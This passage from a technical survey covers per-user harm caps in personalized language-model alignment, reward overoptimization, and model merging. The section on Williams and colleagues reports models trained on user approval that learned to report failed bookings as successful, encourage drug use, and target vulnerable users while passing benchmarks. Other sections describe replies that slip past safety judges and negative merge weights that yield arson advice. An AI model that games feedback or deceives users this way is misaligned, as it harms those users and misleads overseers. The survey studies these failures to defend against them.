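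Huang and colleagues also have a version that needs no reward or safety model. It trains one language model on helpfulness comparisons and another on safety comparisons. The scores are how far each model's probabilities move from the reference model's. A developer could train the safety-comparison model once for everyone, but would have to train a separate helpfulness-comparison model for each user to calculate the multiplier, then do another training run to apply it.

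The developer can reduce the number of models that differ only in their multiplier by rounding each multiplier up to one of a few standard values. This is safe because average harm never rises as λ rises. In the example with two users, rounding 0.75 up to 1 and 4.75 up to 5 lowers both harm rates from 5% to 3.9%. Rounding works well when many users share a reward, for instance because the developer groups similar users. If every user already needs a separately trained adapter, a separate multiplier adds little extra work.

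A developer could also train a single policy that takes the multiplier as an input, along with the prompt and the user's embedding. During training, the developer would draw different values of λ and reward each reply with r_u − λ·c. In use, the system would supply the current λ_u, and a change in the user's tastes would require only a new value of λ_u. The guarantee from the dual derivation would apply to the ideal policy for that λ, though, and a trained network might respond poorly to λ for combinations of tastes and multipliers that were rare in training. To check for this, the developer could raise λ for a sample of users and see whether their harm rates fall.

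There is little evidence on policies conditioned on a multiplier. The nearest method is probably *Controllable Safety Alignment*, which instead conditions the model on a written description of allowed content. *MOSAIC* (2026), a paper on combining safety controls, describes this method as letting users' safety requirements change without retraining.

The training algorithm can also cancel the multiplier without anyone noticing. For the indifferent user, rewards differ only in the term −λ·c, so multiplying λ by six also multiplies the standard deviation that GRPO divides by by six, and the update stays the same. Han observed this in training, where the reward on dangerous prompts depended only on harm. The multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but 10.2% of test replies were harmful, compared with 8.9% without a cap.

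Subtracting the harm score before normalizing is therefore not enough to make per-user multipliers work, although it does prevent a faint preference from overwhelming the penalty. Han tested two remedies. Scaling the reward and the harm score separately before weighting them gave the 4.8% harm rate reported above, but with personal rewards it would again inflate faint preferences. Leaving the rewards unscaled gave a 6.1% harm rate, with less than half as much drift from the starting model. Unscaled rewards look like the better choice for personalization, since λ_u can adapt to each user's scale.

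### Missing tests on language models

No published experiment appears to train language models on learned personal rewards and compare a pooled harm cap with a separate cap for each user. Cai and colleagues propose a shared safety model, and Lin and Brown discuss different tolerances, both without experiments.

The film and game recommender by Hao and colleagues comes closest, because its harm scores depend on the user, although its threshold and penalty weight don't. Its relevance reward counts matches with recommendations from Reddit rather than using a model learned from the user's choices. The relevance and safety rewards are normalized separately before being added, so doubling the safety penalty from 1 to 2 would change almost nothing. A separate weight on the normalized safety reward determines how much safety counts, and it doesn't adjust to keep each user below a cap.

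Researchers could test the caps directly by training personal rewards for people with mild and strong preferences for harmful replies, like the two users in the example. They would apply each kind of cap at the same average harm rate and have independent judges measure harm for every user. They would need to report results for the users with the highest harm rates, because the average would be the same under a pooled cap and a common cap per user even if one group received nearly all the harmful replies.

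## Whether a shared harm model holds up against many personal rewards

A separate cap for each user works only if the harm scores stay accurate as personal rewards change the model's replies. A harm model learns from existing replies, and optimization can produce replies unlike any of them.

### How a learned score fails under optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model trains hard against an imperfect score. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It compared 100,000 pairs of replies and labeled the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the better one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimized language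 models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. This is overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes the early gain and b the later damage, and each method has its own values. Optimization should stop where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results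 up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods like direct preference optimization, so dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent random noise, picking high-scoring replies also favors those whose scores the noise happened to raise. When the noise and the true score follow bell curves of equal width, only half of the apparent gain is real. But such noise can't make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies that lie outside the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

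In these experiments, models at the same KL distance from the starting model had the same gold score with or without the KL penalty. The penalty stopped the language model earlier on the same curve, but it didn't make the proxy more reliable.

Personal rewards reach this point early because they learn from so little data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the true gain from M comparisons and a KL budget K:

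gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. They advise setting K to roughly log(pM), because a larger budget risks overoptimization. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain did grow roughly as the square root of log M.

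Even with p = 1, the most generous case, 30 comparisons support a KL divergence of only about 3.4, which best-of-n reaches at n = 80, while 300,000 comparisons support 12.6. Methods that share most of the reward model between users can go further than 30 comparisons alone would allow. But optimizing a personal reward past its limit mostly exploits errors in that reward, and it still moves the replies away from those the harm model was trained on.

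### What the optimizer needs from a harm model

In the gold-model experiments, the language model was trained to raise the flawed score itself. Under a veto, it is trained to raise the personal reward, and its replies only need a harm score of zero or less. Training therefore doesn't push the harm score to extremes, where it would be least reliable, but a single error, however slight, is enough to let a harmful reply through. A fixed penalty or a cap with a positive multiplier also rewards lower harm scores, so training can exploit errors in both the harm model and the personal reward model.

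Suppose the harm model misses 1% of harmful replies, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that it catches all of 100 harmful candidates is 0.99^100, or 37%, so at least one passes 63% of the time. The chance depends on the miss rate and the number of candidates:

| Harmful candidates | 1% missed | 0.1% missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
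| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A harm model with a tenth of the misses therefore only forces the search to try ten times as many candidates.

Finding such a reply once does little damage unless training then makes it common, but a strong enough reward can do this even under a veto. If the harm model misses 1% of the reckless reply's wordings, the missed wordings make up half of the output at β = 1 once the man's reward for them is about 7.6 points higher than for the safe replies. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% raises the required gap to 9.9 points, so each tenfold reduction in the miss rate adds only 2.3 points.

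### Many searches and the same blind spots

Each personal reward makes different wordings common in replies. One user likes answers written as stories, another likes technical shorthand, and a third likes jokes. A harm model that works for replies in one style may therefore fail in another.

Suppose the harm model has a blind spot that covers 1% of styles. If 1,000 users share one reward, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are exposed. If each has a personal reward that leads to an independently chosen style, about ten users are exposed, and at least one almost certainly is. The shared failure would be obvious in any test, but the scattered ones could easily escape notice, because even if the ten exposed users got harmful replies half the time, the overall rate would be only 0.5%.

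In practice, different safety models often miss the same harmful replies. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial safety judge that gives the probability that a reply is harmful. Of 267 replies that people had labeled harmful, Jev gave 30 at least a 93% probability of being harmless. Among those 30, the open safety classifiers Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard missed 15 and 16, respectively. If the errors were independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed about three.

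Adding Llama-Guard-3 as a second check would cut confident misses from 11.2% to 5.6% of harmful replies. If the two checks' errors were independent, confident misses would fall to about 1.2%.

Clustering also changes the example with 100 candidates. Suppose the harm model misses every harmful reply of one kind, which makes up 1% of harmful replies, and catches all the others. A search for a harmful reply that the model misses succeeds at once among that kind and never among the others. The average miss rate is still 1%, as it is when misses are independent, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't distinguish the two cases. The model gives no protection to a user whose tastes lead to the missed kind, and such a user is more likely to exist when personal rewards are more varied.

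A shared harm model misses the same harms for every user. Users with similar tastes can therefore run into the same failures, and a malicious user who finds a wording that gets past the model can share it with others.

### Training on approval from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how training on approval can single out vulnerable people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had language models simulate users who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over several rounds, they trained the model on those ratings in four settings:

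- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for harmful desires, such as taking drugs.
- In booking conversations, the model's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- In political conversations, users revealed their opinions through their questions.

The model soon learned to encourage drug use, report failed bookings as successful, leave out the risks of harmful choices, and agree with extreme political views. In further tests, larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

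In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made most users give sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from their background descriptions. It encouraged them and gave the others appropriate advice. The trained model scored no differently from the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

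All the simulated users shared one model, which had to infer from the conversation what each user would reward. A personal reward gives the model that information directly. Williams and colleagues expect the effects to get worse if each user has a separate adapter, but they didn't test this.

They tried two ways to prevent the harm. One was to mix general safety examples into every round of training. This improved the benchmark scores but did little to prevent the harm, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The examples probably taught the model to behave well on other kinds of prompts without changing what these users rewarded.

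The other was a veto model, usually GPT-4o-mini, that removed conversations it judged harmful before the next round of training. Filtering reduced harm in some settings but led to subtler harm in others. For example, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of making them. None of the four versions of the filter was clearly best.

The filter screened training examples, which is weaker than checking every reply the user receives. In the therapy and political settings, the model learned harmful behavior from borderline examples that passed the filter, even though language model judges could recognize much of the resulting harm. Checking the final replies would probably have stopped many of the harmful ones in those settings. It would have helped less in the booking and advice conversations, where the judges often missed the problem.

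The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the advice setting unrealistic, so we can't infer from the results how often real users would reward such replies. But OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o suggests that rewarding user approval can also favor harmful flattery in a deployed product.

### Safety judges as training rewards

Lee and colleagues tested how well a harm classifier, Jev, holds up when models are trained directly on its scores. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps, sampling 76,800 replies in each run. For dangerous prompts, the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. For other prompts, the reward was higher if the model didn't refuse. They used a separate classifier, Qwen3Guard, to measure what share of all replies to dangerous prompts were harmful but confidently passed by Jev.

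In the main Llama run, this share fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. It fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, though only seven of the declines were statistically significant. The harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so Jev missed a growing proportion of the harm that remained. A developer who measured progress with Jev alone would overestimate it.

Replacing the probability with a pass-or-fail reward reversed the result. The share of passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs that used this reward. The trained models still complied with fewer harmful requests on HarmBench, a public test, than the original model did (about 16.5%, compared with 28.7%).

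This result is evidence against training on the sign of the harm score alone, because a graded score keeps rewarding the model for moving away from harm after a reply has passed. Sparse feedback may also have contributed. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of replies with equal rewards, and rewards were equal in 92% of groups under the pass-or-fail reward, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was the probability. The increase was significant only on medical prompts (5.2 points) and mental-health prompts (6.7 points), and the change on those prompts was not significant when measured with a second reference model.

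WildGuard worked less well than Jev as a source of graded rewards. In one of two runs, the harmful replies it confidently passed rose significantly, from 0.95% to 2.01%, as measured with gpt-oss-120b, an open language model. Most of the replies behind the increase began with a refusal and then gave the forbidden content. Qwen3Guard missed nearly all of them and showed no increase, so whether a test detects the problem can depend on the reference model.

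In a sample from two Llama runs, only 13.3% of the replies that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged were harmful according to the final human labels. The absolute rates above are therefore probably several times too high, although the direction of change may still be right.

None of these runs had a personal reward that favored harm. On dangerous prompts, the safety judge supplied the whole reward, which is about the easiest case for the judge. The reward for the man with back pain adds an incentive to find harmful replies that the harm model misses, so the decline under Jev's probability doesn't show that a shared harm model would hold up against his reward. No published test appears to optimize many personal rewards against one harm model and then measure that model's errors for each user.

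### Using several harm models

A developer can average several harm models in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied ensembles of ordinary reward models, using a gold model as Gao and colleagues did. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues then tested such ensembles with human preference data.

One study trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five random seeds for pretraining and five for fine-tuning on preferences. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 replies, they disagreed more than half the time, and optimization made the disagreements worse.

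An ensemble can treat such disagreement as a warning. For harm scores, the developer could use

mean + standard deviation

and reject any reply for which the sum is above zero. If five harm models score a reply −1, −1, −1, −1 and +3, the mean is −0.2, which would pass. The standard deviation is 1.6, so the sum is 1.4 and the reply fails. The scores need a common zero for this to work, and the safe and unsafe labels can provide one.

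Ensembles did better than single reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, especially when the members were pretrained separately, but they didn't eliminate reward hacking because the members shared some errors. Language models optimized against the ensembles learned to write summaries that were too long or too short, depending on the task, and assistants overused stock answer formats. In the example, if all five harm models make the same error and score a harmful reply −1, the standard deviation is zero and the reply passes.

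A stronger judge doesn't necessarily remove shared errors either. In Lee and colleagues' work, human labelers identified ten harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them. Raising Jev's confidence threshold from 93% to 99% cut its confident misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of harmful replies, but a second judge would then have to check 63% of all replies.

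Caution also causes more unnecessary refusals. If five harm models each wrongly flag 2% of harmless replies, and their errors are independent, rejecting every reply that at least one model flags would block 9.6% of harmless replies.

### Detecting unfamiliar replies

Another defense looks for replies unlike those the reward model knows. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to compress each reply into a vector z that keeps what predicts human preferences and discards the rest. In simplified form, they maximize

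I(z; preference) − γ·I(z; reply),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and γ sets how strongly the model must compress. This is meant to stop it from relying on irrelevant features such as length.

They then measure how far a new reply lies from the typical replies of the model before reinforcement learning:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here μ is the average vector for the typical replies and Σ describes how they vary, so a departure counts for more in directions where they vary little. If the vectors are normally distributed, D² has a known distribution, and the developer can flag any reply whose D² is larger than that of over 99% of typical replies. During training, a penalty on D² discourages such replies. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the replies that exploited the reward model were outliers. GPT-4 also rated the models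 trained this way above those trained with a standard reward model.

A shared harm model could use the same check, but personalization is supposed to make replies unusual. If a user wants everything in verse, the check might flag harmless poems. This would be less of a problem if the vector kept only information about harm. The developer could test this by comparing the share of harmless personalized replies that are flagged with the 1% expected for typical replies.

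The check would also miss familiar kinds of harm. The reference model already gives the reckless reply 5% of the time, so that reply may not be an outlier. If the harm model wrongly scores it as safe, the reply's distance from typical replies would not reveal the error.

### Limiting the range in which a score counts

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, estimate the point where a score stops being useful and keep training from pushing the score past it. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other whether it had the same intent. They used an average of other text measures in place of human judgment.

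Maximizing either score alone made the stand-in for human judgment rise and then fall. The score's value when that stand-in peaked is called the proxy point. Because the two scores were correlated, the best combination differed from the two separate proxy points. The method uses these points as constraints, adjusting multipliers during training so that each score can reach its proxy point but training stops rewarding further increases.

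For a harm model, the developer could find a score θ below which lower values no longer mean safer replies, and replace the harm score c with max(c, θ). If θ is −3, a reply that scores −12 counts as −3, so the language model gains nothing from pushing scores below −3. When average harm is capped at zero, this also limits safety compensation, in which very safe replies offset harmful ones. A reply at −12 could offset two harmful replies at +6, but once it counts as −3 it offsets only half of one.

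The right value of θ could differ between users, since their rewards correlate differently with the harm score. Finding it requires trustworthy ratings at several stages of training, which would be expensive for thousands of people. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which used the method as a baseline, repeated the search and took the most cautious point it found. A developer could do the same for a varied sample of users and apply the most cautious point to everyone. But a harmful reply that the harm model mistakenly scores at −1 would be inside the trusted range, so this defense wouldn't catch it.

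### Retraining on personalized replies

The harm model can also learn from the replies that personal rewards produce. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for an ordinary reward model. If a developer divides reinforcement learning into k equal parts and trains a new reward model before each, their formula becomes

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The gain from k rounds over a single round is b·d·log k, and setting the slope to zero puts the peak k times as far from the starting model. Four rounds would allow four times the distance, or 16 times the KL divergence. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which can't hold for very large k. Retraining also doesn't change a, so it doesn't remove the part of the problem that comes from random noise.

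Dai and colleagues retrained their harm model in each of the three rounds of Safe RLHF, but they used only one helpfulness reward. With personal rewards, each round needs labels for replies that suit many different tastes. Suppose 5% of the replies from one user's model are harmful but pass the harm model. If the developer labels ten of that model's replies, there is only a 40% chance that the sample includes at least one of the harmful ones.

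Blind spots that affect many users are easier to find and fix. If 50 users have the same problem, ten labels from each should turn up about 25 examples, and one correction to the harm model protects all of them. The developer can find more examples by focusing on replies that pass the harm model and have unusually high personal rewards, since optimization will make those replies common. The developer still needs a random sample to estimate the true rate of harm.

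*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) retrains the reward model, without new labels, to give lower scores to the replies that the language model currently favors while still fitting the original preference data. A harm model retrained this way would give higher harm scores to each user's favorite replies. It could then catch some harmful replies it had missed, but it would also penalize bluntness, verse or anything else a user likes, even though a user liking a reply is no evidence that the reply is harmful.

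New human labels avoid this only if people can agree on them. Two annotators checked the replies from the Lee and colleagues experiments, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement). They never both called the same confident miss harmful. For replies like these, the developer has to decide what counts as harm before retraining can help.

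## Whether harm limits survive model merging and mixed decoding

Training a separate model for every combination of tastes would be expensive. A developer can instead train one model for each taste, such as brevity or humor, and combine a few to suit each user. The developer could check each model against a harm limit in advance, but the user would get replies from a combination that may never have been checked.

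### Averaging parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model, each on a different reward. They then average the copies' parameters,

θ = Σ wᵢ·θᵢ,

where the mixing weights wᵢ are never negative and sum to one. To choose the weights, they try several sets on validation examples and keep the one that scores highest on the user's reward. The result is a single model of the usual size, so it costs no more to run than any of its ingredients.

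The method relies on a working hypothesis that the merged model scores at least as high on every reward as the weighted average of the original models' scores. If this held for harmlessness, merging models that each met a harm cap would always produce a model that met it too. Early tests with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA supported the hypothesis, but the rewards measured qualities such as completeness, factuality and helpfulness, so the results don't settle whether it holds for harmlessness. Rame and colleagues' proof that it approximately holds covers only a simplified case with quadratic rewards.

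In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to conflicting preferences. They trained one model for each of six preferences, which form three opposing pairs, such as concise and detailed replies. A user picks one preference from each pair, and the system averages the three matching models, so six models cover all eight combinations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the merged models won 55% of comparisons with five other methods, the highest share of any method. The comparisons were based on expertise, informativeness and style, so they don't show whether merging made replies more harmful.

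A newer method adds differences between models. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train two copies of a model for each preference, one on the original comparisons and one on the same comparisons with winners and losers swapped. Subtracting the second copy's parameters from the first's gives a preference vector φ. The final model is

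θ = θ_base + Σ ηₚ·φₚ,

where the user can set each coefficient ηₚ. The coefficients don't have to sum to one, and a negative coefficient reverses a preference.

### Combining predictions

Decoding-time mixing keeps the models separate and combines their predictions while they write. In the method of Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, every model gives a probability for each possible next token. The system picks the token with the highest value of

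Π πᵢ^(wᵢ),

which is the same as taking a weighted average of the log probabilities. The models can differ in size as long as they use the same tokens, but the system has to run all of them.

A reward model can also guide a single language model during generation. *PAD* (2024) trains one personalized reward model and uses it this way with several language models, without retraining them. Such methods typically add a multiple of the reward for the reply so far to the log probability of each candidate token.

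### Two limited models can make a harmful mixture

Suppose one model suits users who like blunt replies and another suits users who like gentle ones. For a certain prompt, each can give a blunt safe reply, a gentle safe reply or a harmful reply. Both models meet a harm cap of 10%:

| Model | Blunt, safe | Gentle, safe | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt model | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Gentle model | 0.1% | 89.9% | 10% |
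| One of the two, chosen at random | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Equal mix of log probabilities | 18.7% | 18.7% | 62.5% |

The last row comes from multiplying the two models' probabilities for each reply and taking the square root. Each safe reply gets √(0.899 · 0.001), or about 0.03, and the harmful reply gets √(0.1 · 0.1) = 0.1. The three values add up to about 0.16, so the harmful reply's share is 0.1/0.16, or about 62.5%.

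Multiplying probabilities favors replies that both models give a reasonable probability. Each model gives the other's most likely reply a probability near zero, so the harmful reply has the highest product. Shi and colleagues' method always picks the most likely token, so if these replies differ in their first token, it gives the harmful reply every time. Neither model alone would ever give that reply under the same rule.

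How much harm can increase depends on how much the models overlap. For equal weights, let Z be the sum of √(π₁·π₂) over all possible replies, which is 1 for identical models and 0.16 here. The mixture's harm rate is at most

√(first model's harm rate · second model's harm rate)/Z.

The developer can estimate Z for a prompt by sampling replies from π₁ and averaging √(π₂/π₁). But two models that write long replies in different styles may overlap so little that the bound allows any harm rate.

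If either model gives a reply zero probability, the mixture does too, provided that model's weight is above zero. An exact veto therefore survives mixing, but a very low probability offers much less protection. If the gentle model gave the harmful reply only 0.1% of the time and the gentle, safe reply 99.8% of the time, the mixture would still give the harmful reply 14% of the time. Trained networks practically never assign a probability of exactly zero, so mixing can weaken a veto learned through training.

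Rame and colleagues suggest that models fine-tuned on carefully inspected rewards could set the limits of personalization. In the example, though, an inspector who found a harm rate of 10% in both models would have no reason to expect 62.5% from their combination, so the inspection has to cover mixtures too.

### Averaged multipliers

The same problem shows up in the multipliers. Suppose each model is the ideal solution for its own reward and multiplier, with the same β and reference model:

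πᵢ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((rᵢ(x,y) − λᵢ·c(x,y))/β).

Raising each model to the power wᵢ and multiplying gives

Π πᵢ^(wᵢ) ∝ π_ref · exp((Σ wᵢ·rᵢ − (Σ wᵢ·λᵢ)·c)/β),

because weights that sum to one leave exactly one factor of π_ref. Mixing log probabilities therefore averages the rewards and averages the multipliers. The result is the best model for the averaged reward under the averaged multiplier, but that multiplier may be far from the one the averaged reward needs.

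The probabilities in the example could have come from a reference model that gives each safe reply 45% of the time and the harmful reply 10%. Let β = 1, and let the harm score be 1 for the harmful reply and 0 for the others. These rewards then produce the two models:

| Reward | Blunt, safe | Gentle, safe | Harmful | Multiplier needed for a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt taste | 6.8 | 0 | 6.8 | 0.69 |
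| Gentle taste | 0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.69 |
| Average of the two | 3.4 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 3.40 |

Each user likes the harmful reply exactly as much as their favorite safe one, so a small multiplier of 0.69 is enough to meet the cap for either user. Under the averaged reward, the harmful reply leads both safe ones by 3.4 points, but the average multiplier is still 0.69, about a fifth of what the cap now requires. Giving both models the same multiplier wouldn't prevent this, because they already have the same one.

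Shi and colleagues prove that small training errors in the component models can lower the mixture's objective by only a limited amount, but this doesn't guarantee that harm stays below a cap.

Weights outside the range 0 to 1 can also cancel the harm term, even when they sum to one. For example, if two models have multipliers of 1 and 2, weights of 2 and −1 give a combined multiplier of 2·1 − 1·2 = 0.

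### When users control the weight on harmlessness

Some systems make harmlessness one of the ingredients, so its strength depends on the weight that the user chooses. For the man with back pain, the developer could mix a model trained only on his reward with one trained only to lower the harm score, with a multiplier of 1. With the reference probabilities and scores from the earlier example, the reckless reply has these probabilities:

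| Weight on his model | Weight on harmlessness model | Reckless reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 1 | 0 | 42% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 92% |

Giving the harmlessness model a weight of zero removes the shared limit. A negative weight is worse, because it steers the system toward outputs that the harmlessness model makes unlikely.

Shi and colleagues showed this with two versions of Alpaca-7B trained on BeaverTails comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. With a weight of 1 on the helpfulness model and 0 on the safety model, the average harmlessness score was −8.26. It fell to −11.96 with weights of 2 and −1, and to −14.88 with 5 and −4. At the last setting, the system recommended ways to start a house fire. They point out that nobody had to train an unsafe model for this, because a model that learns what to avoid also learns what the opposite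 would be. Averaging the two models' parameters with the same negative weights produced meaningless repetition.

A developer can refuse negative weights and set a minimum weight for harmlessness. This closes the simplest loophole, but the minimum weight is still a fixed penalty on harm, which a strong enough preference can outweigh.

### Why averaged parameters follow no such formula

The formula for averaging multipliers works because the system averages log probabilities. Averaging parameters has the same effect only if the log probabilities depend linearly on the parameters, apart from the term that makes the probabilities add up to one. Shi and colleagues note that this is true when the models differ only in a final linear layer. In that case, merging the blunt and gentle models would produce the same 62.5% harm rate as mixing them during decoding.

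In a deeper network, parameters multiply one another. In a toy example with one harmful reply and one safe reply, the harmful reply's score relative to the safe one is the product a·b. One model has a = 2 and b = −2, and the other has a = −2 and b = 2. Both give the harmful reply a score of −4 and therefore a probability of 1.8%. Mixing their log probabilities keeps it at 1.8%, but averaging their parameters gives a = b = 0, so the score becomes 0 and the probability rises to 50%.

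Shi and colleagues ran a similar test on T5-large, an older language model. They reversed the signs of two sets of parameters in the last two layers of one model. These parameters multiply each other, so the reversal didn't change the model's output. Merging this model with a second one worked about as well as mixed decoding before the reversal, but clearly worse after it. They also prove that for some rewards, no weighted average of the ingredient models' parameters gives the best model.

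Models fine-tuned from the same starting point usually stay closer together than those in the toy example. Rame and colleagues explain that merging such models approximates averaging their predictions. In one of their experiments, which resembles averaging multipliers, they trained one simulated humanoid to walk with no penalty on forceful movements and another with a penalty weight of 1. Merging the two models balanced speed and caution reasonably well, although training directly with a weight of 0.5 worked slightly better.

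The training method may also affect how predictable a merged model is. Liang and colleagues repeated their training with three random seeds. With direct preference optimization, the harmlessness vectors from different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.999, where 1 means the same direction. With reinforcement learning, the similarity was only 0.21, so a harm check on one merged model may be weak evidence about another built from a new training run.

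### Harmlessness scores after merging

Shi and colleagues' experiments also show what happens when a safe model is combined with less safe ones. They trained three versions of Llama-2-7B with reinforcement learning, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. On a harmlessness score where higher is safer, these models averaged −1.15, 1.62 and 0.45. The table gives the scores of some combinations, with the weighted average of the three models' own scores in the last column:

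| Weights (helpful, harmless, humor) | Mixed log probabilities | Averaged parameters | Weighted average of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.26 | −0.55 | −0.28 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.84 | −0.92 | −0.71 |

If the hypothesis of Rame and colleagues holds, averaged parameters should never score below the last column. They scored below it in seven of the ten combinations that Shi and colleagues tested, though some of the gaps are small. Mixed log probabilities scored below it only once. At every setting, mixing produced more harmless but less helpful responses than merging, so a developer who switches methods would need to change the weights to keep the same balance.

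Mixing can also make output safer. In another test, Shi and colleagues combined three models and measured toxic output on prompts from ToxiGen, a test of hateful language. Alone, a coding model gave toxic text on 5% of prompts, a safety-tuned model on 0% and a third model on 1.1%. Combined with weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15 respectively, they gave toxic text on 0.58% of prompts, compared with 3.9% for picking one of the three at random with those probabilities. The three models presumably had acceptable continuations in common, whereas the blunt and gentle models share only the harmful one.

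Those results are from 2024 and from older models. Liang and colleagues tested merging on newer ones, including Llama-3.1-8B. Their rewarded soup gave equal weight to a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model:

| Method | Harmlessness (harm model) | Harmlessness (GPT-4o, out of 10) | Refusal rate on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 5.57 | 8.60 | 19% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.44 | 8.44 | 21% |
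| Preference vectors | 3.25 | 8.04 | 10% |

The merged model was about as harmless as a model trained under a harm cap, so merging doesn't always damage safety. But this was a favorable case, because half of the mixture was a model trained only for harmlessness. If a user had five preferences, that model's share might be much smaller. The scores are also averages, so they can hide safety compensation.

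Liang and colleagues did test what happens as users add preferences, on Llama-3.2-3B. The average harmlessness scores were:

| Preference vectors added | Harmlessness |
|---|---|
| None | −2.27 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 3.59 |
| Those two and honesty | 3.37 |
| Those two and psychological counseling | 2.91 |
| All four | 2.67 |

The harmlessness score is the harm score with its sign reversed, so a cap of −3 on average harm would hold for the first two vectors but fail once a user added counseling. Honesty and counseling are not harmful preferences, and the harmlessness vector kept its full coefficient of 1 throughout, so fixing a coefficient in parameter space doesn't guarantee that the model stays equally safe. Liang and colleagues attribute the decline in harmlessness to interference between the vectors, and their measure of it rose from 0.41 with two vectors to 2.33 with four.

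### Recalibrating the multiplier

The most direct fix is to recalculate the multiplier for the mixture. In best-of-N tests on two small models, Chittepu and colleagues found that average harm exceeded the cap whenever the multiplier was below the calibrated value. A mixture that inherits a multiplier of 0.69 when it needs 3.40 would also exceed the cap.

The developer can do this calculation without the original rewards by using how far each model's probabilities move from the reference model's, as in Huang and colleagues' version without a reward model. The developer can then use one set of stored replies and harm scores for any mixing weights.

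Users may change their weights at any time, and testing only the original models would miss the worst case. In the example, the blunt and gentle models each need a multiplier of 0.69. A mixture with 10% of one and 90% of the other needs 1.37, a 25–75 mixture needs 2.36, and an equal mixture needs 3.40. The developer could find the highest value over a grid of weights and use it for everyone, but users whose mixtures need less would get blander replies.

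When the system mixes models one token at a time, even the right multiplier is only a heuristic, as it is in Chittepu and colleagues' method. If the developer averages the models' parameters instead, they have to check harm by sampling replies from the merged model itself, because the original models' probabilities don't determine its output.

### Keeping the harm term outside the mixture

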